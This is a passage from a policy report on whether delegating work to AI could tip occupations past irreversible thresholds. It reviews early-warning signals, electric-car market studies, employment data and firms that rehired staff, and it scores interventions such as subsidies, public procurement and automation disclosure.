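In the earlier equation, dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a), the recovery rate near x = 0 equals the threshold, a. If better AI lowered a from 0.5 to 0.1, the average level of delegation might hardly change, but a temporary rise, for instance after a staff shortage, would take five times as long to fade.

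The method works only if conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Abrams and colleagues note that neither a chance shock nor a very rapid change in conditions produces this warning. This seriously limits the method's use for AI, because suppliers release new models all at once. A model that halved the error rate overnight could push a profession past its threshold without recovery slowing first.

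False alarms are a further problem. Successive readings also become more alike when shocks last longer, and variance rises when the quantity being measured grows. If fluctuations stay at a tenth of the level, doubling the level quadruples the variance without any loss of stability. Short records make it hard to distinguish a real difference in correlation from chance. With two years of monthly readings before a change and two years after it, the difference between correlations of 0.61 and 0.90 is about 1.6 standard errors, which most researchers would not consider significant.

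Even a fairly good signal can mislead if thresholds are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100 occupations are close to a threshold, and that the signal detects 8 of them but also goes off in 27 of the other 90. Only 8 of the 35 alarms, fewer than a quarter, are correct. Alkemade and colleagues recommend using such signals to find opportunities for climate policy, but acknowledge that they need better indicators of how close a system is to tipping.

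### Car sales and car advertisements

Car markets have given researchers their best chance to test the method on human behaviour. Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023) examines the market share of petrol and diesel cars from January 2009 to December 2019, before sales of electric and plug-in hybrid cars surged in 2020. Correlation and variance both rose before the surge in the UK, France and China. Germany had the same surge, but the rise in correlation there was unconvincing. Neither measure rose in the United States, where sales did not surge.

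The signal was right in four of the five markets, but a coin toss would do at least as well 19 per cent of the time. The markets were also not independent, because three of them were subject to stricter European Union limits on the average emissions of new cars, which took effect in 2020. The surge may therefore have been a response to these limits, with internal feedback contributing less than the timing suggests.

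The University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* summarises a later study of car sales in 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. Before the pandemic, fluctuations in the market share of conventional cars had become larger and slower. The researchers conclude that Europe and China have passed a tipping point into an irreversible shift to electric cars. Growth rates alone would not have distinguished those markets very clearly, because electric car sales doubled every 1.3 years in the EU, every 1.0 in China and every 1.7 in the United States.

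The two markets had also not reached price parity, which the researchers' models predict for 2025 to 2028 under current policy. Jean-François Mercure, one of the researchers, credits subsidies and regulations with building the critical mass and urges governments to maintain or intensify them. He describes the shift as "quite hard to reverse", which is a weaker claim than calling it irreversible. As long as the policies remain, sales figures cannot show whether the market would carry on without them.

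Germany ran part of that test when it ended its purchase subsidy at short notice in December 2023. According to the country's motor transport authority, fully electric cars fell from 18 per cent of new registrations in 2023 to under 14 per cent in 2024. Some buyers had brought their purchases forward to collect the subsidy, but the fall is still some evidence against the claim that the shift had become self-sustaining. The share recovered to about 19 per cent in 2025. By then cheaper models were on sale and the EU had tightened its emission limits again, so the recovery does not show whether the shift could continue without support.

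Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market*, used more sensitive data. The website Auto Trader gave them the daily number of views of every car advertisement from January 2018 to July 2023, about 94 per cent of them for used cars. They subtracted the long-term trend from the electric share of views, then calculated correlation and variance over a moving two-year window. They call a rise in these measures an early opportunity signal because they regard this tipping point as desirable.

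Both measures rose over the period. To test whether this was chance, Boulton and colleagues shuffled the daily values 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only 1.6 per cent of the shuffled series showed as strong an upward trend in correlation, and fewer than 0.1 per cent showed as strong a trend in variance. But shuffling removes all memory from the data. A fairer comparison, using series whose memory stays constant, might make the result less impressive.

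They also measured how long interest took to fall back after five sudden spikes. It took more than six times as long after the June 2022 spike as after the November 2020 one. However, the first two spikes followed announcements about a future ban on new petrol cars, and the other three followed a fuel shortage and two rises in fuel prices. An announcement is over in a day, but British petrol prices kept rising for weeks after the June 2022 spike, which may be why interest stayed high.

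Views of advertisements for electric cars in two price bands between £10,000 and £20,000 jumped from December 2022 onwards, and Boulton and colleagues suggest that these parts of the market may have tipped. However, they chose the bands after seeing the data, and most of the signals for individual price bands are not statistically significant. The jump could also have an outside cause, since cars from three-year leases entered the used market in early 2023 and pushed prices down. Looking at an advertisement is also free, so interest can change long before anybody buys.

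These studies make it plausible that a market dominated by one technology loses stability before it changes. They are weaker evidence that researchers can use the signal to distinguish a tipping point from other rapid change. The studies are not fully independent, since Boulton, Buxton and Lenton also worked on the sales study. Boulton and colleagues say that researchers need separate evidence that a system can tip, and they rely on Norway for this.

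### Whether the concept does more harm than good

Some critics object to the concept as well as the evidence. Manjana Milkoreit, lead author of the 2018 review of definitions, warned about overuse of the term in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023). Eker and colleagues cite the article for the complaint that researchers often apply the term to any nonlinear change without distinguishing it from similar phenomena. Smith and colleagues cite it for the practical danger of assuming that people who set off a social change can control where it ends.

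Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, doubt that a concept covering ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste can offer much insight into any of them. Social changes that look abrupt often have roots going back decades, and crediting the last event hides earlier causes. Only later generations can judge whether a social change was irreversible, because people usually go on contesting it.

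Researchers dispute even the founding example of a tipping point, the changing racial makeup of American neighbourhoods. Kopp and colleagues cite work by William Easterly that challenges the tipping model, but Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, found that white population growth dropped sharply in most cities once a neighbourhood's minority share passed a point between 5 and 20 per cent. Since decades of census data have not settled this dispute, a few years of data on AI are unlikely to settle a similar one about jobs.

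Kopp and colleagues also question whether warnings of tipping points lead to action. In one experiment they cite, people who read about a climate tipping point felt no more or less able to control climate change than people who read about steady change. If scientists seem to announce a precise threshold and nothing visible happens when the world crosses it, the public may distrust the next warning. A campaign to preserve human roles would run the same risk if it named 2027 as the point of no return.

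The 2026 synthesis by Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit, is partly a reply to criticism of the term "tipping point". They agree that people have stretched the term, so they define it strictly. In response to the charge of false precision, they argue that a threshold is a boundary set by several conditions at once. They see uncertainty about where this boundary lies as a reason to act early, since people make most decisions without precise knowledge.

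The reply from Abrams and colleagues deals well with loose definitions but less well with testing. They want to grade systems on a spectrum by how strongly the systems show each property, and they rate threshold behaviour as weaker in social systems than in any other kind they consider. But almost any observation is consistent with the claim that a system has some tipping behaviour at a boundary that moves. Their reply is therefore convincing only when researchers say beforehand which conditions matter and where the boundary should be.

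Two of Kopp and colleagues' recommendations are useful whichever side is right. The first is that researchers should report abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately, which in practice means giving a result for each test and no overall verdict. The second is that anyone who wants to base policy on tipping points should specify what they would do if, and only if, they knew one was near. A regulator that would protect training posts anyway does not need to find the threshold first.

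### What data on AI use and jobs can show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok (both August 2026). Both figures come from the same question, which matters because a change in wording can create a jump that looks like abrupt adoption.

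Almost any theory can fit two readings. The table projects them using a straight line, the S-shaped curve without a threshold, and the earlier threshold equation with *a* = 10 per cent. Each projection uses the speed that matches both readings.

| Model | July 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 28% | 34% |
| S-shaped curve without a threshold | 29% | 37% |
| Threshold at 10%, already crossed | 36% | 74% |

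If 37 per cent of firms use AI in July 2028, that will be evidence against a tipping point at 10 per cent, but not against one at 50 per cent. If 74 per cent do, the cause could be a sharp fall in price rather than a tipping point. The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of what happens to human roles, because a firm where one employee drafts emails with AI counts the same as one that has closed its call centre.

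Employment data come closer. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the same researchers, reported a relative decline of 13 per cent. The gap seems to be growing, but as the newer paper's title indicates, there is no sign that AI is displacing workers in general.

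Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, can be done from home, and employers may hesitate to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) found that software engineers at a large company who sat near their teammates received more feedback on their code, especially if they were young. That advantage largely disappeared when the offices closed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that their result held when they excluded occupations suited to remote work. If remote work is the main cause, the gap should also appear in remote jobs with little exposure to AI, and should narrow where staff return to the office.

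Even if AI explains the whole gap, that would not show a tipping point, because a steady fall in the price of AI could widen the gap every year without any feedback. The feedback that matters works through training. When firms that stopped hiring beginners run short of experienced people, they might delegate more work to AI. They might equally pay more and hire beginners again, which would be balancing feedback. To see which happens, researchers would have to follow the firms that cut junior hiring first and compare their later hiring with that of similar firms.

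### Firms that brought people back

Some firms have already gone back to hiring people for work they had given to AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality and that Klarna was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was partial, as the company said later that year that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

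Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts. McDonald's ended a test of AI order-taking at more than 100 American drive-throughs in 2024 and left the job to its staff, but said it still saw a future for the technology.

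These cases show that a firm can reverse a decision to delegate within weeks or a couple of years, which counts against the idea that any delegation soon becomes permanent. But the workers were still in their jobs or easy to replace, and none of the cases tests what happens after a decade, when experienced people have left the occupation. News reports also cover dramatic reversals more often than firms that regret a decision and live with it, so they don't show how common rehiring is.

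Rehiring doesn't rule out hysteresis either. In the earlier cost example, a firm moves to AI if the error rate is below 2.3 per cent and goes back to people only if it is above 3.8 per cent. A firm that expects 2 per cent and then discovers that the true rate is 5 per cent will therefore move to AI and back again. Klarna and the bank both seem to have misjudged how well AI worked. A better test would be a firm that judged this correctly, delegated, and then faced a moderate rise in the cost of AI.

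### Studies that could decide the matter

One experiment would be to withdraw AI and watch what people do when they get it back. Governments and suppliers sometimes run this experiment unintentionally. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for most of April 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output dropped by about half for two working days before recovering. But the use of tools for evading the block also rose, so output may have recovered because programmers regained access to ChatGPT, rather than because they regained the skill to work without it. A study therefore has to record who actually uses AI during the withdrawal.

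An employer could withdraw AI from randomly chosen teams for one, three, six or twelve months, then let them use it as they liked. If delegation has a threshold, teams should return to heavy delegation after a short withdrawal but stay at a low level after a long enough one, because the longer withdrawal would have moved them back below the threshold. If all the teams return to the same level at the same pace, regardless of how long they went without AI, that would be evidence against a tipping point. Testing the teams' unaided work before, during and after the withdrawal would fill the gap in existing studies of skill loss and show whether relearning plays any part.

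Researchers already study the effects of AI by comparing similar workplaces that introduce it at different times. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used a company's gradual introduction of an AI assistant to over 5,000 customer support agents and found that it raised problems solved per hour by an average of 15 per cent. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than before they had it, which is evidence against a rapid loss of skill in that job. To look for a threshold, an employer would also have to vary how many people in each office start with AI. The three explanations below predict different results after ten units of time.

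| What determines use | Office that starts at 20% | Office that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 30% | 4% | 96% |
| S-shaped growth without a threshold | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Each person's own needs, which AI meets for 35% of staff | 35% | 35% |

Divergence between the offices would point to a threshold, while convergence on the same level, whether high or low, would count against one. The employer would need to randomly assign dozens of offices, since a single enthusiastic manager could make two offices diverge.

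The most direct way to test whether a change will last is to end the subsidy or rule that produced it. Suppose a public agency requires a person to review every automated decision in some offices, and reviewers examine 90 per cent of cases there, compared with 30 per cent in similar offices without the rule. The agency then lifts the rule in half of the offices that have it, chosen at random. If review stays near 90 per cent for several years, it has become self-sustaining. If it drops to 30 per cent, the rule worked only while it was in force, which counts against tipping. Review at 60 per cent after six months could be part of a slow decline, so the agency would have to keep measuring. It should also avoid announcing the end date early, because managers who know that a rule is temporary may never reorganise their work around it.

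The same design can test for tipping in the other direction. An employer that has paid for AI licences could start charging departments for them. If, at the new price, departments that had delegated most of a task carry on while those that never had licences decline to start, delegation has some hysteresis. If both groups end up delegating the same amount, there is no hysteresis.

Even if experiments in individual offices found no tipping point, the profession as a whole could still have one, because an office that has lost its experts can hire new ones from elsewhere and a whole profession cannot. Thresholds that depend on training courses, wages or the supply of teachers would show up only in comparisons between regions or countries. Random assignment is rarely possible in such comparisons, and differences in law or industry could explain the result.

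Researchers should state the expected threshold in advance, whatever the study design, because a search through any long data series will find a point where the trend changes most. If they try 20 possible thresholds, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by accident, they have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false threshold. Andreoni and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting, before they ran their experiments, which experimental societies would tip. When the data already exist, researchers can locate the threshold in one part of the sample and test it in the rest, as Card and colleagues did for each city they studied.

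A useful forecast includes the measure, the threshold, the conditions and the period. For example, researchers might predict that, where AI costs at least half as much as a person, claims offices delegating more than 40 per cent of cases to AI at the end of 2027 will delegate a larger share two years later, while those below 40 per cent will delegate a smaller share. The researchers should not tell the offices about the forecast until the two years are over, because managers who knew of it might act to prevent the predicted change. The forecast fails if offices on both sides of 40 per cent move in the same direction while costs stay within the stated range, even if researchers later find a threshold that fits the data better.

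## Comparing interventions to preserve human roles

A government that wants to keep people in their roles will have more proposals than it has the money or parliamentary time to pursue, and little evidence on most of them. Mealy and colleagues faced the same problem in climate policy. They devised a scoring method that they say could also serve other social and economic goals.

### How Mealy and colleagues score a proposal

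The method rates a proposal on nine elements under three headings.

| Heading | Element | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger potential | Criticality | Does the proposal use a threshold, a critical node or a critical moment? |
| | Barriers | Who would lose by it, and can their resistance be overcome? |
| | Lock-in | What would stop a later government from reversing it? |
| Impact potential | Size | How large is the effect compared with the cost? |
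| | Scale | Could the change spread to other sectors or countries? |
| | Speed | Would results come in time to matter? |
| Risk potential | Uncertainty | Has anyone tried something similar? |
| | Side effects | What harm could it do by accident? |
| | Trade-offs | What would it make worse elsewhere? |

Experts from universities, industry, government and civil society made 20 climate proposals. Mealy and colleagues rated each element of each proposal as favourable, unfavourable or in between, then ranked the proposals by overall rating. The top three had mostly favourable ratings and no unfavourable ones.

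One of the three was investment in clean energy technologies whose costs keep falling. Modelling by Way and colleagues suggested that if renewables and storage continued to spread at current rates, global energy emissions could fall by as much as 80 per cent by 2040. Solar power had already reached price parity in China and India, and manufacturers retain what they learn about making panels more cheaply. Fossil fuel lobbies also resist support for renewables less fiercely than policies that hurt them directly.

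Another intervention was to change how central banks value collateral, the assets that commercial banks pledge to them. If a central bank counts fossil fuel assets at less than their usual value, commercial banks have a reason to finance cleaner ones. Central banks are critical nodes, so the effect could be fast and large. But Mealy and colleagues considered this riskier than investing in clean energy, because a central bank could lose its reputation for neutrality.

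The last was a requirement for companies to report their financial risks from climate change. International financial bodies were already preparing standards, and rules in one country could influence others.

Mealy and colleagues call their ratings subjective and say that other assessors could reach different ones. They would have preferred a tested model of each system, but detailed modelling did not exist for every proposal.

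Adding up ratings can also rank a policy with one decisive flaw above a better policy. If a favourable rating counts as 2 and an in-between one as 1, a policy that is excellent except that the next government will certainly repeal it scores 16 out of 18. A clearly better policy, with six favourable ratings and three in-between ones, scores only 15.

Something like this happened to climate disclosure. Mealy and colleagues cited the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which was working on its own rules, as an example of how such rules could spread. According to AP's *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas* (2026), the SEC approved them in March 2024, with three Democratic commissioners in favour and two Republicans against. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* reports that the SEC suspended the rules within a month because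 of lawsuits, stopped defending them in March 2025 and proposed in May 2026 to rescind them. They had never taken effect. The method does include an assessment of whether an intervention could be reversed, but here the assessors seem to have been too optimistic, at least about the United States.

### Six candidates

The next two tables apply the method to six ways of preserving human roles. The ratings are this report's own, and Mealy and colleagues assessed none of these proposals. Readers who weigh the evidence differently could reasonably change several ratings.

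| Intervention | Feedback it would use | Kick or shift | Who could start it | Who would resist | Would the effect outlast the support? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or apprenticeship subsidies | More trainees share the fixed cost of training, and some later teach | Kick | Finance ministries | Taxpayers, firms that do not qualify | Only while AI's cost stays within a certain range | Paying for jobs that would exist anyway |
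| Required unaided practice | People who keep a skill have less reason to delegate | Shift | Professional regulators, hospitals, airlines | Employers who lose output | Only if the rule was strict enough | Worse service during practice |
| Labels for human-made work | Each honest label makes unlabelled work more suspect | Shift | Guilds, trade associations | Sellers of AI-made work | Only while someone checks the labels | False labels |
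| Decisions reserved for people | Reviewers and the people they protect defend the rule | Shift | Legislatures, unions through contracts | Employers, software suppliers | Unlikely after a repeal | Reviewers who approve everything |
| Public procurement that requires human involvement | Suppliers who build a human service for the state can sell it to others | Kick for one contract, shift as a standing policy | Any ministry or city | Suppliers, budget officials | Possibly, if suppliers have reorganised | Paying more for a token person |
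| Company disclosure of automation | Staff, customers, investors and rivals react to the figures | Shift | Labour and financial regulators | Employers, trade groups | Unlikely once reporting stops | Investors reward automation |

The second table condenses the nine elements into one rating for each heading. A favourable rating for risk means that the risk is low.

| Intervention | Trigger | Impact | Risk | Total |
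|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | In between | In between | Favourable | 4 |
| Reserved decisions | In between | Favourable | In between | 4 |
| Procurement | Favourable | In between | In between | 4 |
| Unaided practice | Favourable | Unfavourable | In between | 3 |
| Labels | In between | Unfavourable | In between | 2 |
| Disclosure | In between | In between | Unfavourable | 2 |

Procurement, reserved decisions and subsidies tie for first place, and the choice between them depends on which criterion the assessor cares about most. Procurement ranks first if trigger potential is counted twice, reserved decisions if impact is counted twice, and subsidies if risk is counted twice. Labels and disclosure stay in the lower half of the table under all three weightings.

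Unaided practice rates poorly on impact because it protects a skill without protecting the job that uses it. Labels also rate poorly on impact because they affect only buyers who care who made the product. Reserving decisions for humans could affect every employer in a country, but the evidence on human reviewers is too mixed to justify a better rating on risk.

The candidate interventions can also support one another. Mealy and colleagues scored proposals one at a time but acknowledge that one policy can make another more effective. For example, a law that reserves decisions for people needs reviewers who can recognise an error, which takes training and practice. If a government passed the law but let the training posts disappear, it would soon have reviewers who could not do this.

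### Subsidies that end

The earlier cost example suggested that a temporary wage subsidy has a lasting effect only if employing people has increasing returns. Evidence from Sweden is more encouraging. The government cut the payroll tax on workers aged 26 or under for about eight years, then restored it. *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2021) found that three years after the repeal, employment at those ages was still as high as the tax cut had made it. This may be because job advertisements had come to discriminate less against young people.

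However, Swedish employers could not replace young workers with something that got cheaper every year. Subsidies also waste money on jobs that employers would have offered anyway. If a government pays 10,000 for each of 1,000 apprenticeships and 700 of them would have existed without the subsidy, each additional apprenticeship costs about 33,000.

A given budget could preserve more human roles if it subsidised beginners in occupations that supply experienced people to many others, even if different occupations are losing more jobs. Junior auditors, for instance, often become finance managers elsewhere. This idea is based on an analogy with carbon taxes. Mealy and colleagues cite research by King and colleagues, who found that raising these taxes in sectors chosen for their position in the production network can cut emissions more than targeting the heaviest emitters.

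### Governments as customers

Governments in rich countries spend roughly an eighth of national income on goods and services, so they can create demand for human work without regulating anyone else. A city that hires a company to answer questions about benefits could require that every caller can reach a person with the authority to correct a mistake. The authority matters more than the access, because without it the city would be paying someone only to relay the software's decisions.

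Such a clause need not be expensive. Suppose a service receives a million calls a year, and each costs 0.5 when AI answers it and 5 when a person does. Using only AI would cost 0.5 million, and using only people would cost 5 million. If AI answers every call first and a fifth of callers then ask for a person, the total is 1.5 million. That is three times the cost of using only AI, but a budget official could compare it with the cost of the errors that people correct.

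*Government green procurement spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) suggests that purchasing rules can have effects beyond the contract. It found that in Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard, private developers also adopted the standard more often, and local suppliers invested in the expertise it required.

American federal contractors have had to take steps to recruit minority workers. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) followed workplaces that gained and lost contractor status. Five years after the obligation began, the black share of employees was on average 0.8 percentage points higher, and it kept growing after the obligation ended. Miller attributes this partly to employers having improved how they screen applicants, which they had no reason to undo. The effect is small, but a campaign for human roles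 would need its gains to persist in the same way. A supplier that has trained staff and rebuilt its complaints process around them might likewise keep both once it was no longer required to.

Procurement also has a political advantage. Alkemade and colleagues note that a policy gains supporters when people soon receive benefits they can trace to it. A caller who reaches a helpful person notices the benefit at once, while most people protected by a required reviewer do not notice it right away. However, a new administration can drop the clause from the next contract without a vote.

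### What a company would disclose

The climate version of disclosure did very well in the original ranking. Farmer and colleagues expected it to work through share prices. The oil company Total reported in 2017 that lowering its assumed oil price from $80 to $72 a barrel would cut the value of its assets by over $4 billion and halve its profits. Farmer and colleagues argue that the Paris Agreement implies a price closer to $20 to $40. If oil companies had to assume prices that low, investors would value them less, the companies would find it harder to develop new fields, and renewable energy would face weaker competition.

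Eker and colleagues classify financial disclosure as a kick. A law that makes companies report every year changes the rules, so "shift" describes it better, although the first reports could also act as a kick to share prices.

A useful company report on automation would state how much of the work AI does without a person in each main occupation. For decisions about credit, insurance claims, dismissal and similar matters, it would give the share that a person reviewed, how long each review took and how often the review changed the result. It would also count the beginners the company hired and trained, because layoff figures do not show a hiring freeze.

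New York has come closest to requiring this. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System for Tracking AI-Related* (2026) describes the AI Labor Information Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2026 and Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto. The act would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI and how many positions they had left unfilled, and describe the tasks that AI performs and any human oversight. The penalty for not reporting would be up to $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which is too small to matter to a multinational, though it would matter to a firm with 60 employees.

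According to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), the state's annual report would use aggregate data, broken down by sector, region and business size. Legislators could learn a good deal from this data, but customers and investors could not see what any one company had done. The bill would therefore produce little of the reaction that Farmer and colleagues hoped for in climate policy. It would also mostly avoid the risk that investors reward the companies that automate fastest.

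### Whether companies would tell the truth

New York has already tried a simpler form of disclosure. Since March 2025, employers who give notice of a mass layoff have had to say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to it. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and that none said yes.

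Other counts differ widely. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributes 142,393 American job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of all cuts. But National Law Review cites a Gallup poll in which 1 per cent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason.

The audience may explain part of the difference. Oracle said in its annual SEC filing that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, which fell from 162,000 to 141,000 in a year. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting its staff from about 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. Companies have a reason to tell shareholders about automation, because it suggests that profits will rise, but telling a labour department only brings bad publicity.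 They may even be tempted to credit AI with cuts that have other causes. The New York filings and the national figures also cover different companies, so the audience can't explain the whole difference.

David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that employers often cannot tell whether AI caused a layoff, because most AI tools make workers more productive without directly replacing anyone. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas adds that combining employers' unreliable answers could mislead legislators. He would rather get data on AI use from the companies that build the systems.

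These are good reasons to avoid asking about causes. A company would have to guess how many people it would employ if AI did not exist, but it can count how many beginners it hired and how many decisions a person reviewed. An inspector can also check those numbers.

Industry resistance probably depends on whether reporting is compulsory. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters of a federal bill under which companies could volunteer data on AI use. Agencies could not draw an "adverse inference" from a refusal. Companies with flattering figures would presumably be the first to take part. By contrast, trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against a New York bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate output. Governor Hochul vetoed it in November 2026, citing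 practical problems and possible conflict with free speech law, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The two bills cover different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What climate disclosure has achieved

The best evidence that disclosure works comes from rules that took effect, such as Britain's requirement that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that these companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European firms, with no significant change in their profit margins.

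Large industrial sites in the United States report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures for each site. Tomar (2023) found in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* that sites reduced emissions by 7.9 per cent after publication began. Tomar's evidence suggests that managers compared their sites with others and tried to catch up.

Cuts of about 8 per cent are worth having at such a low cost, but they are far too small to make disclosure a sensitive intervention point. Neither study shows the large fall in the value of fossil fuel companies that Farmer and colleagues thought possible.

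Governments are also weakening the disclosure rules. Besides the SEC's retreat, the European Union agreed in December 2025 to limit its sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) predicts that investors will keep asking for climate data even if the SEC repeals its rules, and points to international standards that companies could use instead. Investors ask because they believe climate change could cost them money, and it is unclear whether they would believe the same about automation.

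### How disclosure could speed up automation

Comparison with rivals helped to reduce emissions, but it could work against preserving human roles. A manager whose company has automated 10 per cent of its claims work will probably feel behind on learning that competitors have automated 40 per cent.

Investors could add to the pressure. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000, pays 400 in wages and 500 in other costs, and makes a profit of 100. AI takes over a quarter of the paid work at a fifth of the cost. The company saves 100 in wages, pays 20 for AI and makes a profit of 180. Investors would see the higher profit even without a special report, but the report would also show them which competitors still did everything by hand and could gain 80 by automating. They could then press those managers to follow. The effect is so strong because profit is a small difference between large numbers. The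 same arithmetic underlies Total's estimate that taking a tenth off its assumed oil price would halve its profits.

Some evidence suggests that investors think this way. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, ranked American companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. This reaction to new technology isn't direct evidence about disclosure, but it does suggest that investors saw replaceable work as an opportunity. Workers may own some of these shares through their pension funds, which makes it harder to divide people into likely supporters and opponents of disclosure.

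Investors might react with caution as well as enthusiasm if the report also covered risks, as company reports under climate rules do. Automation has risks that a simple percentage doesn't show. Suppose an insurer makes 100,000 decisions a year without human review, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and one wrong decision in twenty leads to a legal claim costing $20,000. The insurer then faces $1 million a year in claims. Investors would also want to know whether anyone on the staff could still do the work if the AI supplier failed or raised its price.

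Customers and employees might react differently from investors. Applicants could avoid a firm that no longer trains beginners, unions could use the figures in negotiations, and regulators could inspect the companies with the fewest reviews. These reactions would help most where workers are scarce or customers can easily go elsewhere. Otherwise, investors are likely to have the most influence.

Companies might also improve the published number without improving anything else. Denmark has required larger firms to produce pay statistics for men and women since 2006. Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues found in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022) that the pay gap narrowed mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. A company that had to publish the share of decisions a person reviewed could raise it to 100 per cent by having someone approve every decision without checking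 it, so the report should also include the time spent on reviews and their results.

The effect could therefore go either way, which is why the risk rating is unfavourable. A regulator could start by having companies report confidentially to a statistical office, and publish company figures only for decisions and training, where a high human share is less likely to look wasteful.

### Roles that are not worth keeping

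The first objection to preserving roles by design is that many of them are dull or dangerous and nobody would miss them. Telephone operator was once among the most common jobs for young American women, until AT&T replaced most operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that this did not lower employment among later generations of young women, who found other work, some of it in new occupations, so a law preserving the switchboards would have protected very little.

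The operators who held the jobs at the time were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or not working at all. This supports helping the people affected, which a government can do without preserving the role.

Lock-in makes the objection more serious. Mealy and colleagues count lock-in as a merit, because a good change should be hard to reverse, but they also cite the QWERTY keyboard as a technology that can stay in use without being the best. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949 and was still enforcing the ban more than seventy years later. A rule that protects human work can outlive its purpose in the same way.

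The best reply is to protect roles selectively. Protection is easier to defend for a benefits officer, who can correct an injustice, than for a petrol attendant, who decides nothing important. It is also easier to defend for work through which people learn to fill roles like the benefits officer's. Legislators could also require a review every few years in which a role's defenders have to show what the people in it changed. Reviews would make protection less permanent and give opponents a regular chance to end it, but without them legislators would have to guess today which roles will still matter in thirty years.

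### People who would gain from cheaper services

Protecting human roles can also harm people who already lack access to the human service. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. A rule that reserved all legal advice for lawyers would preserve the lawyers' role, but it would deny AI advice to someone who is facing eviction and has no other source of advice.

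This is a strong argument against reserving whole services for people, but a weaker one against reserving particular decisions. A tenant could prepare a case with AI and still have a human judge decide it. The city in the procurement example could offer instant answers to everyone and let those who asked deal with a person. Some conflict would remain, because every reserved decision adds expense or delay. Where people wait months for a decision, a faster automated one with a right of appeal to a person may serve them better.

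### Competition from places without the rule

If one country makes its companies employ people and another does not, customers may buy from the second. Climate policy has the same problem, and since 2026 the European Union has charged importers of steel, cement and certain other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. A similar charge on automated services would be very difficult to administer, because a customs officer can't tell whether a person reviewed an insurance claim.

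Some rules are easier for companies to escape than others. An employer can avoid a rule about who does accounting in California by moving the accounts elsewhere, but a rule about how employers may dismiss workers in California applies wherever the software runs. Procurement rules are also hard to escape, since a city can set the same condition for every bidder. Local rules are therefore most durable when they are tied to the person affected or to the buyer. They offer little protection to work that companies can sell across borders, such as translation and programming. For such work, subsidies are safer than mandates because they lower the cost of employing people instead of raising it.

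### Steady support instead of leverage

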